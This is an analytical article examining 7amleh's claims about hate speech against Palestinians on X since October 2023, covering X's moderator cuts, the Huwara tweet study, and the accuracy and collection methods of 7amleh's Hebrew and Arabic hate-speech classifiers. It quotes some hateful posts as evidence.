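# 7amleh on hate speech and moderation failures on X after October 2023

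## 7amleh, and how X's moderation changed under Elon Musk

7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, is a non-profit organisation that defends the digital rights of Palestinians, chiefly their freedom to post and their protection from abuse online. Its name is the Arabic word for "campaign", with the 7 representing a letter that the Latin alphabet lacks. Nadim Nashif is its general director. It publishes research and presses technology companies and governments to change their policies. It has counted hateful posts since well before the present war. According to Al-Shabaka's *The Rise in Hate Speech Targeting Palestinians in Israeli Social Media*, 7amleh found 474,250 insulting, racist or inciting posts against Palestinians on Israeli social media in 2018, about one every 66 seconds. Facebook carried 66% of the incitement and Twitter 16%, though the number on Twitter had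 more than doubled in a year.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following summer. Since Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza began, 7amleh has said that X leaves most Hebrew incitement against Palestinians alone, and that it silences Palestinians less than Facebook, Instagram and TikTok do. Moderating very little would produce both results, even though the claims seem to conflict. So it matters what 7amleh thinks X should have stopped, and how much moderating X could still do.

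Much of 7amleh's evidence comes through its Palestinian Observatory for Digital Rights Violations, known as 7or. The observatory collects reports of censorship, where a platform has removed or restricted Palestinian content, and reports of harmful content aimed at Palestinians. For 2023, it lists 1,606 cases of censorship and 2,740 of harmful content across all platforms. It also shows results from the Violence Indicator, 7amleh's automated tool for detecting hateful posts.

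### What 7amleh counts and what X forbids

7amleh defines hate speech as content that attacks or degrades people for a trait such as nationality, race, religion, gender or political opinion. It defines incitement as content that calls for violence, expresses hope for it or glorifies it, and so creates a risk of harm, which is broader than most legal definitions. Dehumanising content describes people as animals, insects or less than human. One post can fit all three categories. *The Impact of X Platform's Content Moderation Policies*, Abukhater's 2024 position paper for 7amleh, gives the example of a deputy mayor of Jerusalem who in December 2023 called stripped and blindfolded detainees in Gaza "hundreds of ants" and "sub-humans" and wrote of burying them alive. The post came down after someone reported it.

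X's written rules come close to 7amleh's definition. Its hateful conduct policy bars attacks on people over race, ethnicity or national origin, among other traits. Its violent speech policy says users may not "threaten, incite, glorify, or express a desire for violence or harm", which covers hoping for harm as well as calling for it. In its *TERREG Report 2023*, a filing under the EU's regulation on terrorist content, X treats even gratitude that someone came to physical harm as glorification. The clearest difference is that 7amleh's definition includes political opinion, which is not among X's protected categories. X's rule on incitement is about as broad as 7amleh's, so the dispute is mostly about enforcement.

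X's *DSA Transparency Report 2023* (2023) describes a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X may enforce its rules by labelling a post and making it harder to find instead of deleting it. (The DSA is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to act on illegal content, assess risks and report on their moderation.) The next filing, X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024), covers 21 October 2023 to 31 March 2024. For hateful conduct, X mostly restricted the reach of posts (475,708 restrictions and 3,598 removals), while for violent speech it mostly removed them (194,657 removals and 5,359 restrictions).

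X may have demoted a hateful post that is still online, so a count of surviving posts doesn't show whether X acted on them. A surviving call to burn a village is better evidence that X did nothing, because X mostly deletes violent speech. However, the enforcement figures come from X's reporting on the EU, and its practice in Hebrew could differ.

### Fewer moderators, more software

Musk wanted a platform with fewer limits on speech, and he cut the staff who enforced them. Abukhater cites reports that 1,213 trust and safety specialists have left since the takeover, "nearly eliminating" the teams that dealt with abuse. "Nearly eliminating" is too strong, since X still reported more than two thousand moderators a year later. Jones (2023) recounts in *Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino face first global crisis on X* that Yoel Roth left as head of trust and safety in November 2022 and his successor,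 Ella Irwin, left in June 2023. The post was vacant when the war began. Musk had also dissolved the Trust and Safety Council, a volunteer advisory body of about 100 civil and human rights groups. Abukhater also counts the company's human rights team among the losses. An outside group such as 7amleh would ordinarily have taken its complaints to these staff and advisers.

X also changed the blue check, which had marked accounts that Twitter judged "authentic, notable, and active". From April 2023, any paying subscriber could have one. 7amleh has mixed views on this change. Abukhater expects more impersonation and false news, but also thinks the change helped independent Palestinian journalists and researchers by letting them reach readers on roughly equal terms with large news organisations. In September 2023, X began asking for government identity documents and chose an Israeli company, Au10tix,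 to process them. 7amleh objected to that choice on privacy grounds.

X relied on Community Notes to counter falsehoods. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and a note appears publicly once enough contributors with different viewpoints rate it helpful. Twitter was testing the system before Musk arrived, and Abukhater cites an April 2022 MIT study that found contributors were much more likely to check posts by their political opponents. During the war, a note accused Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, of "twisted logic" over a post about civilian deaths in Gaza, Israel and the West Bank. The note disappeared after users complained. The tool has a more basic limitation for 7amleh's purposes, because a demand to wipe out a village makes no factual claim for a note to correct, and the post stays up.

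On Hebrew, 7amleh points to the staffing table in X's first DSA report, from autumn 2023. Abukhater cites its figures of 2,294 human reviewers for English, 12 for Arabic and 2 for Hebrew, and the Daily Dot found the same Arabic and Hebrew figures there. According to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), 2,294 was X's whole moderation team worldwide, and X counted every member as an English speaker. The two Hebrew reviewers were therefore part of that total. Fortune (2023) placed all 2,294 in the EU, which if anything makes X look better in a comparison with the 6,125 moderators it gives for TikTok.

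Two later reports bring the numbers forward to autumn 2024.

| Period of X's report | All moderators | English | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August to 20 October 2023 | 2,294 | 2,294 | 12 | 2 |
| 21 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | 1,726 | 1,535 | 27 | 2 |
| 1 April to 30 September 2024 | 1,275 | 1,117 | not listed | not listed |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because in the later reports X counted each person once, under a primary language, but the overall fall of 44% in a year is clear. The number of Arabic moderators more than doubled in the first months of the war, while the number of Hebrew moderators stayed at two. Neither language appears in the main table of X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024, where the listed languages add up to exactly 1,275, the size of the whole team. Taken literally, this means that no moderator had Arabic or Hebrew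 as a primary language, but X may instead have stopped listing languages from outside the EU and counted those moderators under English. These figures are two years old, and today's team may look different. Large platforms must report twice a year, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) records that a first round of reports in a common format was due in February 2026.

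Euronews (2024) reported that X's EU policy lead, Anna Zizola, defended the cuts at a conference in Brussels in May 2024, after the European Commission had asked about them. She said a lengthy assessment by the company had found automated tools more effective than human staff. That could be true for English but not for Hebrew, because the tools still depend on people who can read the language. X says its models learn from posts labelled by human reviewers, and that people check a test sample item by item before a launch. X's report for April to September 2024 breaks down appeals and overturned decisions by language, but only for EU languages, so outsiders cannot test Zizola's claim for Hebrew or Arabic.

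X had only two Hebrew moderators, but Hebrew has perhaps nine million speakers and Arabic several hundred million, so X had more moderators per speaker for Hebrew than for Arabic. The table therefore does not support the idea that X neglected Hebrew in favour of Arabic, since it had few moderators for either language. Dividing by the volume of posts is a fairer test than raw headcount. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* reports that Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese still have proportionally fewer moderators on this measure, and that X mainly prioritises English.

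7amleh's software flagged nearly 3 million instances of hateful or inciting Hebrew content on X between 6 October and 31 December 2023, or about 34,000 a day. Even if nine in ten were false alarms, two people would each have had about 1,700 posts to judge every day, so X depended almost entirely on its own software to moderate Hebrew content.

It is harder to tell how much of this is due to Musk. X published no such table before the DSA required one, so there is no earlier Hebrew figure to compare with the two. *The Real-World Impact of Online Incitement on Palestinians and Other Vulnerable Communities* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2023) cites an assessment from before the takeover that found Twitter lacked the staff, language skills and cultural knowledge to operate globally. The company was therefore already weak outside English before Musk made it smaller.

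### Huwara, early 2023

7amleh's warning that posts on X precede attacks on Palestinians rests largely on events in one village, Huwara, in the northern West Bank. In late February 2023, a Palestinian gunman shot dead two Israeli settlers. A crowd of settlers then stormed the village and burned homes and vehicles, and one Palestinian died of a gunshot wound. The New Arab's *Report reveals Israeli hate speech ahead of Hawara settler rampage* (2023) reported more than 350 injured Palestinians and described the attack as revenge for the killings.

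In June 7amleh (2023) published a study of tweets by Israelis. It collected 15,250 Hebrew tweets from January to the end of March that carried the hashtag "Huwara" or "Wipe out Huwara", and ran them through a sentiment analysis algorithm, which classifies text as positive or negative in tone. It found that 80.2% of the tweets, or about 12,200, included negative content against the village and its residents. The intensity rose, according to 7amleh, on the eve of the attack, which it dated to the night of 27 February. From that day to the end of March it counted an average of 188 negative tweets a day, from around 158 accounts. Some were explicit, such as one from 26 February in which a user wrote of wanting to burn the village rather than calm things down.

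The collection included every Hebrew tweet with either hashtag. "Huwara" is just the name of the place, so the hashtag could appear on a news report or a condemnation of the settlers as easily as on a threat. Negative tone is a much looser test than incitement, since a tweet that calls the village hostile is negative but does not call for any action. 7amleh later described the results without these distinctions. By September 2023 Domínguez de Olazábal, the organisation's EU advocacy officer, was writing that more than 80% of the tweets included harmful content that incited violence, racism and hatred. In the 2024 position paper, Abukhater writes that all 15,250 contained "direct incitement". That is wrong by the study's own numbers, since about 3,000 of the tweets were not even negative. Nobody has published a count of how many called for violence. Domínguez de Olazábal also states that Twitter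 took down none of the inciting posts 7amleh identified, which would be a serious failure even if only a small fraction of the tweets were inciting.

7amleh's language about cause is just as inconsistent. The June release says the tweets contributed to the attacks. Domínguez de Olazábal writes of a "disturbing correlation", then a few paragraphs later describes the violence as a consequence of Twitter's inaction. 7amleh's *Racism and Incitement Index* for 2023 says the incitement "translated into real-world harm".

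The study can support only a correlation, and the correlation has an obvious rival explanation. The shooting of the two settlers would have set off furious tweets about Huwara and a revenge attack on the town even if none of the attackers had ever opened Twitter. Because the shooting could have produced both, their rising together is weak evidence that either caused the other.

The timing also makes it harder to argue that the tweets caused the attack. The index and the caption to a photograph of a burnt truck in Domínguez de Olazábal's article both date the attack to 26 February, a day earlier than the study does. If the earlier date is right, some of the tweets that 7amleh places on the eve of the violence were posted during it. People also tweet about an attack once it has happened. At 188 a day, roughly 6,200 negative tweets were posted from 27 February to the end of March. These are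 about half of all the negative tweets in the study, and they cannot have caused an attack that had already begun.

7amleh asserts that online attacks help to organise violence on the ground, but tone scores for two hashtags cannot show this. Better evidence would be tweets that named a time and place to gather, testimony that attackers had read the tweets, or a comparison with villages where tweets surged and no attack followed.

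None of this excuses leaving up a call to burn a village. In 7amleh's October 2023 appeal to X, Nashif said such tweets "can potentially translate into real-world attacks on Palestinians", which is more careful wording than in some of the organisation's publications. That warning does not require proof that the posts cause attacks. If surges of violent posts regularly preceded attacks, a platform or police force could treat them as a warning without knowing why. But it would need to know how often such surges are not followed by attacks, and a study of one village, chosen because settlers had attacked it, cannot show that.

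## How 7amleh's software detects incitement in Hebrew and Arabic

For the Huwara study, 7amleh scored tweets for positive or negative tone. On 19 October, in the second week of the Gaza war, it introduced the Violence Indicator, a tool made for hate speech. The tool is a language model, software trained on labelled examples of text, that automatically sorts Hebrew posts into hateful and harmless. 7amleh (2023) reported that the tool had found more than 103,000 instances of hate speech or incitement in 120,000 posts. 7amleh's totals in the millions all come from this tool, so their accuracy depends on how accurately it sorts posts.

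### From a post to a statistic

*Racism and Incitement Index 2024* (Salahat and Qadi, 2025) describes how 7amleh collects posts from X by searching for terms on its list of hateful and violent keywords and hashtags. A Hebrew post that calls for burning Gaza is therefore not counted if it contains none of those terms. The search also collects harmless posts that contain a listed term, which the software then has to filter out. For Facebook, 7amleh instead draws up a list of hundreds of pages and collects their posts and comments, whatever words they use.

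7amleh's own classifiers do that filtering. They detect whether the text contains hate speech and assign a motive: political, racial, religious, gender-based or other. In 2024, about 70% of the flagged posts were labelled "political", which the index defines as opposition to or support for an ideology, group or figure. This very broad category can also include Israelis abusing one another over politics, and Salahat and Qadi don't explain how the software separates an attack on Palestinians from a post in which one Israeli calls another a traitor.

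Large language models, of the kind behind ChatGPT, then sort the posts into narrower categories. The categories in *Hashtag Palestine 2025* (Qadi, 2026) are hate speech, incitement, insults, smearing and others. The counts for these five categories add up exactly to the year's total, so each post seems to get only one label. The total counts all posts equally, whether they contain an insult or a call to kill.

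The software's results appear on 7or, where 7amleh's *The Palestinian Observatory of Digital Rights Violations* offers a real-time indicator for both languages. People handle the reports that users submit, checking each one, asking for any missing information and passing the case to the platform. A 7amleh briefing from autumn 2023 counted the two separately, listing 1,009 "verified violations" from users and more than 590,000 "model-classified cases" from the software. In its press releases, 7amleh is less careful about this distinction and says it also "documented" the cases the software found.

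Sorting posts by their words can miss hostility that uses no hostile words. Salahat and Qadi looked for posts gloating over Palestinian citizens of Israel hit by rockets, and found 9,289. The phrases they list include "how fun", "finally" and "worth celebrating", which are hateful only as a reply to news of the victims. They concede that the real number may be much larger. Sorting by words can just as easily flag posts that aren't hateful. In their chapter on Jerusalem, the most common words in the flagged content include "terrorists", "murder" and "massacre", and an Israeli mourning someone killed on 7 October would use the same ones. A good classifier can tell grief from a threat, but only by using more than vocabulary.

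### The Arabic version

The Arabic indicator mainly covers hostility among Palestinians, while the Hebrew one covers hostility towards them from outside. When it launched the Arabic tool in July 2024, 7amleh (2024) said that it detects violent content and hate speech "among Palestinians", sorted by gender, political background, religious background and other factors. Ahmad Qadi, who manages monitoring at 7amleh, described the aim as combating online threats within Palestinian society.

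7amleh ran the Arabic model retrospectively on posts from the start of 2024 and found about 261,000 violent items. Of these, 48.6% were based on gender. About 13,000 items (5%) were on X, and nearly all the rest were on Facebook. The launch announcement did not include an accuracy figure.

The Hebrew and Arabic totals don't show which side incites more, because neither tool is designed to count Arabic posts that call for violence against Israelis or Jews. 7amleh's data therefore can't show how many of those posts X leaves up.

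### The Hebrew corpus of 2023

A month before the war, 7amleh's director, Nadim Nashif, and three researchers at Birzeit University in the West Bank published a collection of labelled Hebrew tweets for training this kind of software. *Offensive Hebrew Corpus and Detection using BERT* (Hamad, Jarrar and colleagues, 2023) describes how they gathered 15,881 tweets from December 2020 and January 2021 using 55 keywords. These ranged from violent terms, such as "slaughter" and "let it burn", to neutral ones, such as "Gaza", "Muslim" and "settler". The paper's printed sample of the list mistranslates "Hamas" as the ordinary Hebrew word for "enthusiasm", which is what the group's name means in Arabic. If the team searched for the word as printed, it collected irrelevant tweets expressing enthusiasm and missed many about Hamas.

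Three Palestinian graduate students from Haifa, who speak Arabic and Hebrew, labelled the tweets under an expert's supervision. "Hate" meant criticising, attacking or degrading someone because of race, colour, religion, nationality or gender. "Violence" meant endorsing physical harm to anyone, for any reason. Two further labels covered vulgar insults and pornography. The students and the expert marked 1,200 tweets, 7.6% of the total, as offensive. They labelled 631 of these as hate and 454 as violence.

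Some choices are debatable. One tweet under "hate" tells Ahmad Tibi, an Arab member of Israel's parliament, that he is an Arab nationalist who wants to destroy Israel as a Jewish state. The tweet is hostile, but many people would call it political argument. Another example curses the Israeli journalist Ilana Dayan, so the corpus also includes abuse unrelated to Palestinians.

Researchers usually have several people label the same posts independently and measure how often they agree. If people can't agree on what is hateful, their labels give software no consistent pattern to learn. Hamad and colleagues could not run a full agreement test because the students were no longer available. Instead, they had an outside reviewer check 3,355 of the labelled tweets, and they take the reviewer's 73 changes to the offensive labels as a sign of high agreement. This is weaker evidence than independent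 labelling, because a reviewer who sees an existing label may leave it unchanged.

It is also unclear how the labelling was divided. According to the paper, each student labelled about 5,300 tweets and the expert reviewed them all. In a conference talk in December 2023, Hamad and colleagues said that each student labelled 2,000 and the expert labelled the remaining 9,000, which would be more than half of the total.

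To test whether software could learn from the labels, the team further trained two existing Hebrew language models on a nearly balanced set of offensive and harmless tweets. The better model, AlephBERT, correctly classified 68% of 500 tweets held back for testing. Labelling every tweet harmless would have scored about 52%. AlephBERT reached 86% when the team trained and tested it on Facebook comments labelled by Israeli researchers, but a version trained on those comments scored 57% on the team's own tweets. Hamad and colleagues suspect that the two groups followed different labelling guidelines, because what offends one community may not offend another. The gap could also come from differences between tweets and Facebook comments.

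No source says that 7amleh built the Violence Indicator on this corpus. The timing and Nashif's part in the paper make a link plausible, and the talk included a prototype dashboard that followed 75 Israeli politicians' accounts. But neither the paper nor the talk mentions the indicator, and the corpus lacks the motive labels that the indicator assigns. Qadi says only that the tool was trained on data annotated by "7amleh's team". The 68% therefore can't be treated as the indicator's accuracy. The corpus does give a rough idea of how much hate a keyword search brings in.

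### What 84% accuracy means

For the 2024 index, Salahat and Qadi estimate the system's accuracy at 84%. They don't say how the errors divide between hateful posts the software missed and harmless ones it flagged. They also don't give its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, which matters most for a count. Precision depends heavily on how common hate is among the posts the software analyzes.

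Suppose the software correctly classifies 84% of hateful posts and 84% of harmless ones. In a set of 100,000 posts of which 7.6% are hateful, as in the corpus, it would flag 6,384 of the 7,600 hateful posts. It would also flag 16% of the 92,400 harmless posts, or 14,784. Only about 30% of the roughly 21,200 flagged posts would be hateful.

| Hateful posts per 100,000 | Flagged posts | Precision |
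|---|---|---|
| 7,600 | 21,168 | 30% |
| 25,000 | 33,000 | 64% |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 84% |
| 80,000 | 70,400 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 84,000 | 100% |

In the top row, the count is almost three times too high. In the 50,000 row, the two kinds of error cancel out and the total is right, though one flagged post in six is still harmless. Above 50,000, the software undercounts. Software that is 84% accurate can therefore overcount by a lot or undercount modestly, depending on which posts the keywords collect.

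The share in the top row is probably too low for the war, because the corpus dates from a calmer period and its keywords included many neutral words, while 7amleh describes its current list as hateful and violent terms. Nobody can work out how much higher the true share is without having people read a random sample of the collected posts.

### The October 2023 figures

7amleh's first wartime numbers do not fit this model. On 12 October 2023, 7amleh reported more than 19,000 hateful or inciting Hebrew tweets since 7 October. 7amleh's *Over 48 CSOs urge Tech companies to respect Palestinian digital rights* (2023), a joint statement from the next day, gives the number examined as 23,000, so 83% were flagged. A week later, 103,000 of 120,000 were flagged, or 86%.

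If the software missed 16% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, it could flag at most 84% of any batch, even if every post were hateful. Under that assumption, the later figure is impossible, and the earlier one would require about 98% of the tweets to be hateful.

One partial explanation is that the software may catch nearly all hateful posts but also flag many harmless ones. If 7amleh measured its 84% accuracy on a test set that was half hateful, then at the extreme the software would catch every hateful post and wrongly flag 32% of the harmless ones. Even then, about 79% of the posts in a batch would have to be hateful for the software to flag 86% of them.

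Either the great majority of the 120,000 posts were hateful, or the October version was less accurate than the one 7amleh described for 2024. Both are plausible. A search for violent keywords in Hebrew posts from the days after the Hamas attack could well have returned mostly hateful material. But the model was new, and the posts were full of words like "terrorists" and "massacre" whether or not their writers were threatening anyone. If only half of the posts were hateful, the software must have flagged at least 72% of the harmless ones.

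Loose counting may have added to the total. 7amleh put 30% of the first 19,000 tweets in a category called "fake news or promoting violence and incitement", and the release does not separate false rumours from calls for violence. The later release counts "instances", so a post that was both hateful and inciting might have been counted twice.

Neither 83% nor 86% can be taken as the share of all Hebrew posts on X that were hateful. The joint statement's wording, "19,000 violent tweets out of 23,000 Hebrew tweets", could be read that way, and the statement doesn't explain how 7amleh chose the 23,000. They were clearly a selection, since 7amleh later reported an average of 23 violent or hateful posts a minute after 7 October across the platforms it monitored, or about 33,000 a day, most of them on X.

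More recent work points to a different error pattern. 7amleh's *Votes under Suspicion*, a study of the 2026 Israeli election, found that 6.7% of Hebrew content contained incitement or racism against Palestinian citizens of Israel. Software that wrongly flags 16% of harmless posts could not produce a figure that low on its own. The difference could be due to human review of part of the sample, the study's narrower target, or a better model.

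### Who checks the labels

7amleh campaigns against the platforms it measures, and it also picks the keywords, labels the training data and publishes the totals. Its counts may still be honest, but outsiders need a way to check them. Anyone can download the 2023 corpus through SinaLab's *Hebrew Corpus* and check its labels. For the indicator, Salahat and Qadi publish neither the keyword list nor any test results. Qadi recommends that technology companies disclose how their automated systems work, "including keyword lists in relevant languages", and it is fair to ask the same of 7amleh.

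7amleh justifies using its own annotators by saying that they understand the language, context and political meaning of a post. Hamad and colleagues also say that the work requires people who know both Israeli and Palestinian culture and politics, and that such people are hard to find. This is a good reason to have Palestinians from Haifa on the panel, but it doesn't justify having nobody else, given how badly the model trained on Israeli labels did on the Palestinian annotators' labels. Having a mixed group label a few hundred flagged posts, without seeing the software's labels or each other's, would answer most of the doubts about precision and take little work.

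### When the supply of posts changes

The totals also depend on how many posts 7amleh can collect. X changed its data access rules on 28 January 2024, so 7amleh had to change how it collected posts. From September 2024, higher costs also affected how much it collected. Salahat and Qadi warn readers not to interpret any later fall in the numbers as a fall in hate speech. The same caution applies to rises, since collecting more posts would increase the count even if what people post stayed the same.

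These limits particularly affect the 2024 timeline. Salahat and Qadi identify spikes in June, July and August but none in the autumn, when Israel sent ground troops into Lebanon and Iran fired missiles at Israel. They acknowledge that reduced collection may have hidden some spikes.

Collecting old posts creates a different distortion. 7amleh says it launched the indicator in October 2023 but gives a total for the whole year, so the software must have processed months of earlier posts. If 7amleh collected those posts afterwards, it would have missed any that platforms had already deleted. This would make a platform that deletes a lot look better, and X look worse by comparison.

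The break in 7amleh's annual totals is clearest in 2025. Qadi reports 125,947 violent or harmful Hebrew posts for the year, about 1% of the total for 2024. He calls this "a huge number" and gives no reason for the drop. Hebrew hate speech is very unlikely to have fallen by 99% in a year, so 7amleh probably collected far fewer posts or changed what it counted, and its annual totals cannot be read as a trend.

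## What 7amleh found on X, and how Facebook, Instagram and TikTok compare

Before 7amleh had the Violence Indicator, its yearly totals were in the hundreds of thousands. Palestina Komitee's *Anti-Palestinian social media incitement in Israel continues to rise* gives 495,000 violent posts for 2019, and 7amleh (2023) counted 620,000 for 2021 and 685,000 for 2022. The total for 2023 was over 10 million. Most of that increase must come from the new software, because hostility to Palestinians in Hebrew surely did not grow almost fifteenfold in a year, even one that ended in war. Only the totals from 2023 onwards are worth comparing with one another, and even they should be compared cautiously.

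### How much the war raised the numbers

On 14 November 2023, 7amleh (2023) announced that it had used the indicator to find more than one million instances of Hebrew hate speech or incitement since 7 October, most of them on X. Abukhater counted nearly three million on X alone by the end of December. For all of 2023, 7amleh reported over 10 million instances on three platforms, three-quarters of them on X. For 2024, Salahat and Qadi counted 12,482,041 posts on X and Facebook, with 187 million interactions in total, or about 15 per post.

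| Period | Platforms | Flagged Hebrew posts | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2023 | several | about 7 million | 18 |
| 7 October to 14 November 2023 | several | over 1 million | 18 |
| 6 October to 31 December 2023 | X only | nearly 3 million | 23 to 24 |
| All of 2023 | three | over 10 million | 19 |
| All of 2024 | X and Facebook | 12,482,041 | 23.6 |

The rate for 2024 is 7amleh's own, and the others come from dividing each total by the length of its period. Misbar's *Increased Hebrew Incitement Against Palestinians Aligns With Israeli Aggression on Gaza* (2024) reports that 7amleh's index for 2023 recorded 19 posts a minute before 7 October and 23 afterwards. That rise of about a fifth is surprisingly small for what 7amleh called an unprecedented increase. CyberWell, an Israeli non-profit organisation that tracks antisemitism online, recorded a much sharper rise.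 *Arabic and English Antisemitism on Social Media Platforms Post-October 7* (Andre'ev, Portnoy and Cohen Montemayor, 2024) reports that CyberWell's software flagged 6,959 probably antisemitic posts in the 25 days before the attack and 12,949 in the 25 days from 7 October, an increase of 86%.

7amleh's two rates may not be comparable. Nearly three million posts on X over 87 days comes to 23 or 24 a minute, which would account for 7amleh's whole rate of 23 without any posts from Facebook or other platforms. If that rate covers only X, it should be compared with the rate on X before the war. Facebook accounted for 24.57% of the 7 million posts from January to September, so X had at most three-quarters of them, or about 13 a minute. On that reading, the rate of flagged posts on X rose by about 75% or more, which is much closer to CyberWell's figure and easier to believe than the rise of a fifth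 that 7amleh's two rates imply.

The running totals from that autumn show that the collection was unsteady. The 103,000 instances that 7amleh reported for 7 to 18 October work out at six a minute, a third of the rate for the months before the war. Between mid-November and the end of December, the rate was close to 30. Hostility in Hebrew posts can't have fallen in the first twelve days of the war, so 7amleh was probably still expanding its collection. The war almost certainly increased hate speech, but these numbers can't show by how much. The 2024 figure of 23.6 doesn't show that hostility held steady either, because by then 7amleh was counting two platforms under different data access rules.

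Reports from the public are further evidence that the drop to 125,947 flagged posts in 2025 did not reflect a real fall in hate speech. Qadi counts 2,910 cases of harmful content that people submitted to 7or that year, slightly more than the 2,740 in 2023. If Hebrew hate speech had nearly disappeared, those reports should have fallen too. Nearly 90% of the posts that the software flagged in 2025 were on X.

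### What the posts were about

One flagged post that Salahat and Qadi print wishes death on all Gazans, and another advocates "transfer", meaning the removal of Arabs from the West Bank, as a completely legitimate solution. Some posts in the index for 2023 came from politicians. Misbar mentions one by Nissim Vaturi, a member of Israel's parliament, that called for erasing Gaza.

The mix of motives has barely changed. The software labelled 68% of the posts political and 29% racist in the first weeks of the war, and 70% political and 28% racial in 2024. Gender accounted for 83,553 posts in 2024 and "other" for 110,026, which leaves about 43,500 for religion, or 0.3% of the total. 7amleh's press release for the 2024 index named religion among the main drivers, which is wrong by its own figures, although a post that attacks "Arabs" may well also express religious hostility that a single label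 would not show.

In 2023, according to Misbar, the count rose around the settlers' attack on Huwara and an Israeli assault on the city of Jenin. Salahat and Qadi describe a direct correlation between violence on the ground and hate online, but they attribute the largest peak of 2024, at the beginning of June, to Israeli arguments over an American proposal for a deal on Gaza and a UN Security Council resolution on a ceasefire. Incitement also peaked around Israel's two elections in 2019. Domestic political argument seems to raise the numbers at least as reliably as fighting does, so some of the June posts may be Israelis abusing one another over the deal.

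In one of two narrower analyses, Salahat and Qadi found 8,484 violent or hateful posts about Palestinian residents of Jerusalem, 7,480 on X and 1,004 on Facebook. They searched for terms such as "East Jerusalem", "the Old City" and "Jews from Jerusalem", and for the names of Palestinian neighbourhoods such as Silwan and Shuafat. A hateful post can contain one of these terms without being about Palestinians who live in the city. The number of these posts rose and fell with the overall count, and Salahat and Qadi infer that Palestinians face the same hostility wherever they live. The simpler explanation is that both counts rose whenever 7amleh collected more posts.

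The 9,289 posts gloating over Palestinian citizens of Israel hit by rockets are harder to explain away. Salahat and Qadi's list includes one phrase about the enemy eliminating itself and another expressing regret that only one person died. In its press release, 7amleh says the posts celebrated deaths from "airstrikes", which would make most readers think of Israeli attacks on Gaza. The mistake obscures the fact that the writers were mocking fellow citizens who had been hit by missiles fired at Israel.

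Together, the Jerusalem and rocket posts make up less than 0.2% of the 2024 total. They show what kinds of abuse Palestinians face on these platforms, but very little about how common each kind is.

### X against Facebook

Of the posts 7amleh flagged in 2024, 9,863,060 (79%) were on X and 2,618,981 (21%) on Facebook, although 87% of Israeli users are on Facebook and only 37% are on X. Dividing each platform's posts by its share of users widens the gap from about four to one to about nine to one. Salahat and Qadi conclude that the contrast between the platforms proves X does not moderate violent Hebrew content "at all", though they qualify this with "almost" four pages later.

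The nine-to-one ratio, however, compares a search of X for hateful keywords with a list of Facebook pages and their comments. Suppose each platform carried 10 million hateful Hebrew posts. A keyword search that caught 80% of those on X would find 8 million, while a list of pages that hosted 20% of those on Facebook would yield 2 million. The split would be 80 to 20, almost exactly what 7amleh reports, even though both platforms carried the same number of hateful posts. A list of pages would also miss hostile posts in private groups and on personal profiles.

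Salahat and Qadi add that most of the hate was on X even though their Facebook data came from twice as many users. This comparison has the same flaw, because users entered the X data by posting a hateful keyword but could enter the Facebook data by leaving any comment on a listed page. The share of Israelis who use a platform is also weak evidence of how much they post there, or whether they go there to argue about politics or to look at family photos.

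Moderation also doesn't explain such a large gap well, because by 7amleh's account Facebook was hardly moderating Hebrew either. Salahat and Qadi recount that a 2021 review by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had no working software to detect Hebrew hate speech. Internal documents from October 2023 showed that Meta's later attempt wasn't effective. If neither company was catching much, most of the ninefold difference must come from something other than enforcement.

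Twitter had also overtaken Facebook in 7amleh's counts before Musk bought it. Facebook's share fell from 66% in 2018 to 41% in 2019, while Twitter's rose from 16% to 30%. PNN reported that Facebook's share was down to about 19% in the index covering the unrest of May 2021. Speri and Biddle quote a 7amleh report that discusses the Bennett-Lapid coalition formed that year and calls Twitter "the main platform for violent discourse" against Palestinians inside Israel. 7amleh's methods may have changed over those years, but if Twitter led while it had a full trust and safety team, Musk's cuts alone can't explain its lead in 2024.

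The total number of flagged posts doesn't show how well X moderates Hebrew, because 7amleh's index doesn't track how many were later removed. X removed at least one, the post by the deputy mayor of Jerusalem, after someone reported it, so saying that X doesn't moderate Hebrew at all is too strong. It may well be right that X moderates almost no Hebrew, but the evidence for that is that it had two Hebrew reviewers in the first months of the war, not the 79%.

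### Reports of harm and reports of censorship

7or offers a different comparison because it relies on people to submit complaints. In 2023, X accounted for 33% of the 2,740 reports of harmful content (about 900), second only to Facebook, but 2% of the 1,606 reports of censorship (about 32). Facebook, Instagram and TikTok together accounted for 93% of the censorship reports, or nearly 1,500.

The hate speech in these figures alarms Abukhater, but he also sees "reasons for optimism" about X. It has stayed open to Palestinian voices that other platforms silence, and it lets independent journalists and human rights advocates answer news coverage they consider distorted. He even sees some use in the incitement that stays up, since posts by Israeli officials may serve as evidence in court. This is awkward for 7amleh, because the removals it asks for would also take such evidence out of public view,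 which is a reason to want platforms to keep copies of what they delete.

Volunteers' reports depend on who uses a platform and who has heard of 7or. If few Palestinians post on X, few will complain that X removed their posts. Sada Social, another Palestinian group, found a smaller difference between X and the other platforms. Global Voices' *Digital erasure* (2025) reports that Sada Social counted more than 25,000 violations against Palestinian content in 2024, with 31% on Instagram, 27% on TikTok, 24% on Facebook and 12% on X. X's share is six times what 7or found a year earlier.

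Abukhater gives X 556 million monthly users worldwide, against roughly 6 billion for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok combined. Per user, 7or recorded about four times as many complaints of censorship on the other three platforms as on X, while Sada Social recorded about 60% more on X. These rates are based on worldwide users, and Palestinians may prefer Instagram or Facebook by a wide margin, so Sada Social's figures don't show that X censors more. But the claim that X censors less depends heavily on which group's count is used.

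7or's ranking of the companies also changes from month to month. The figures below combine harmful content and censorship.

| Month | Meta's platforms | X | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 104 | 234 | 15 |
| May 2025 | 204 | 127 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 152 | 64 | 49 |

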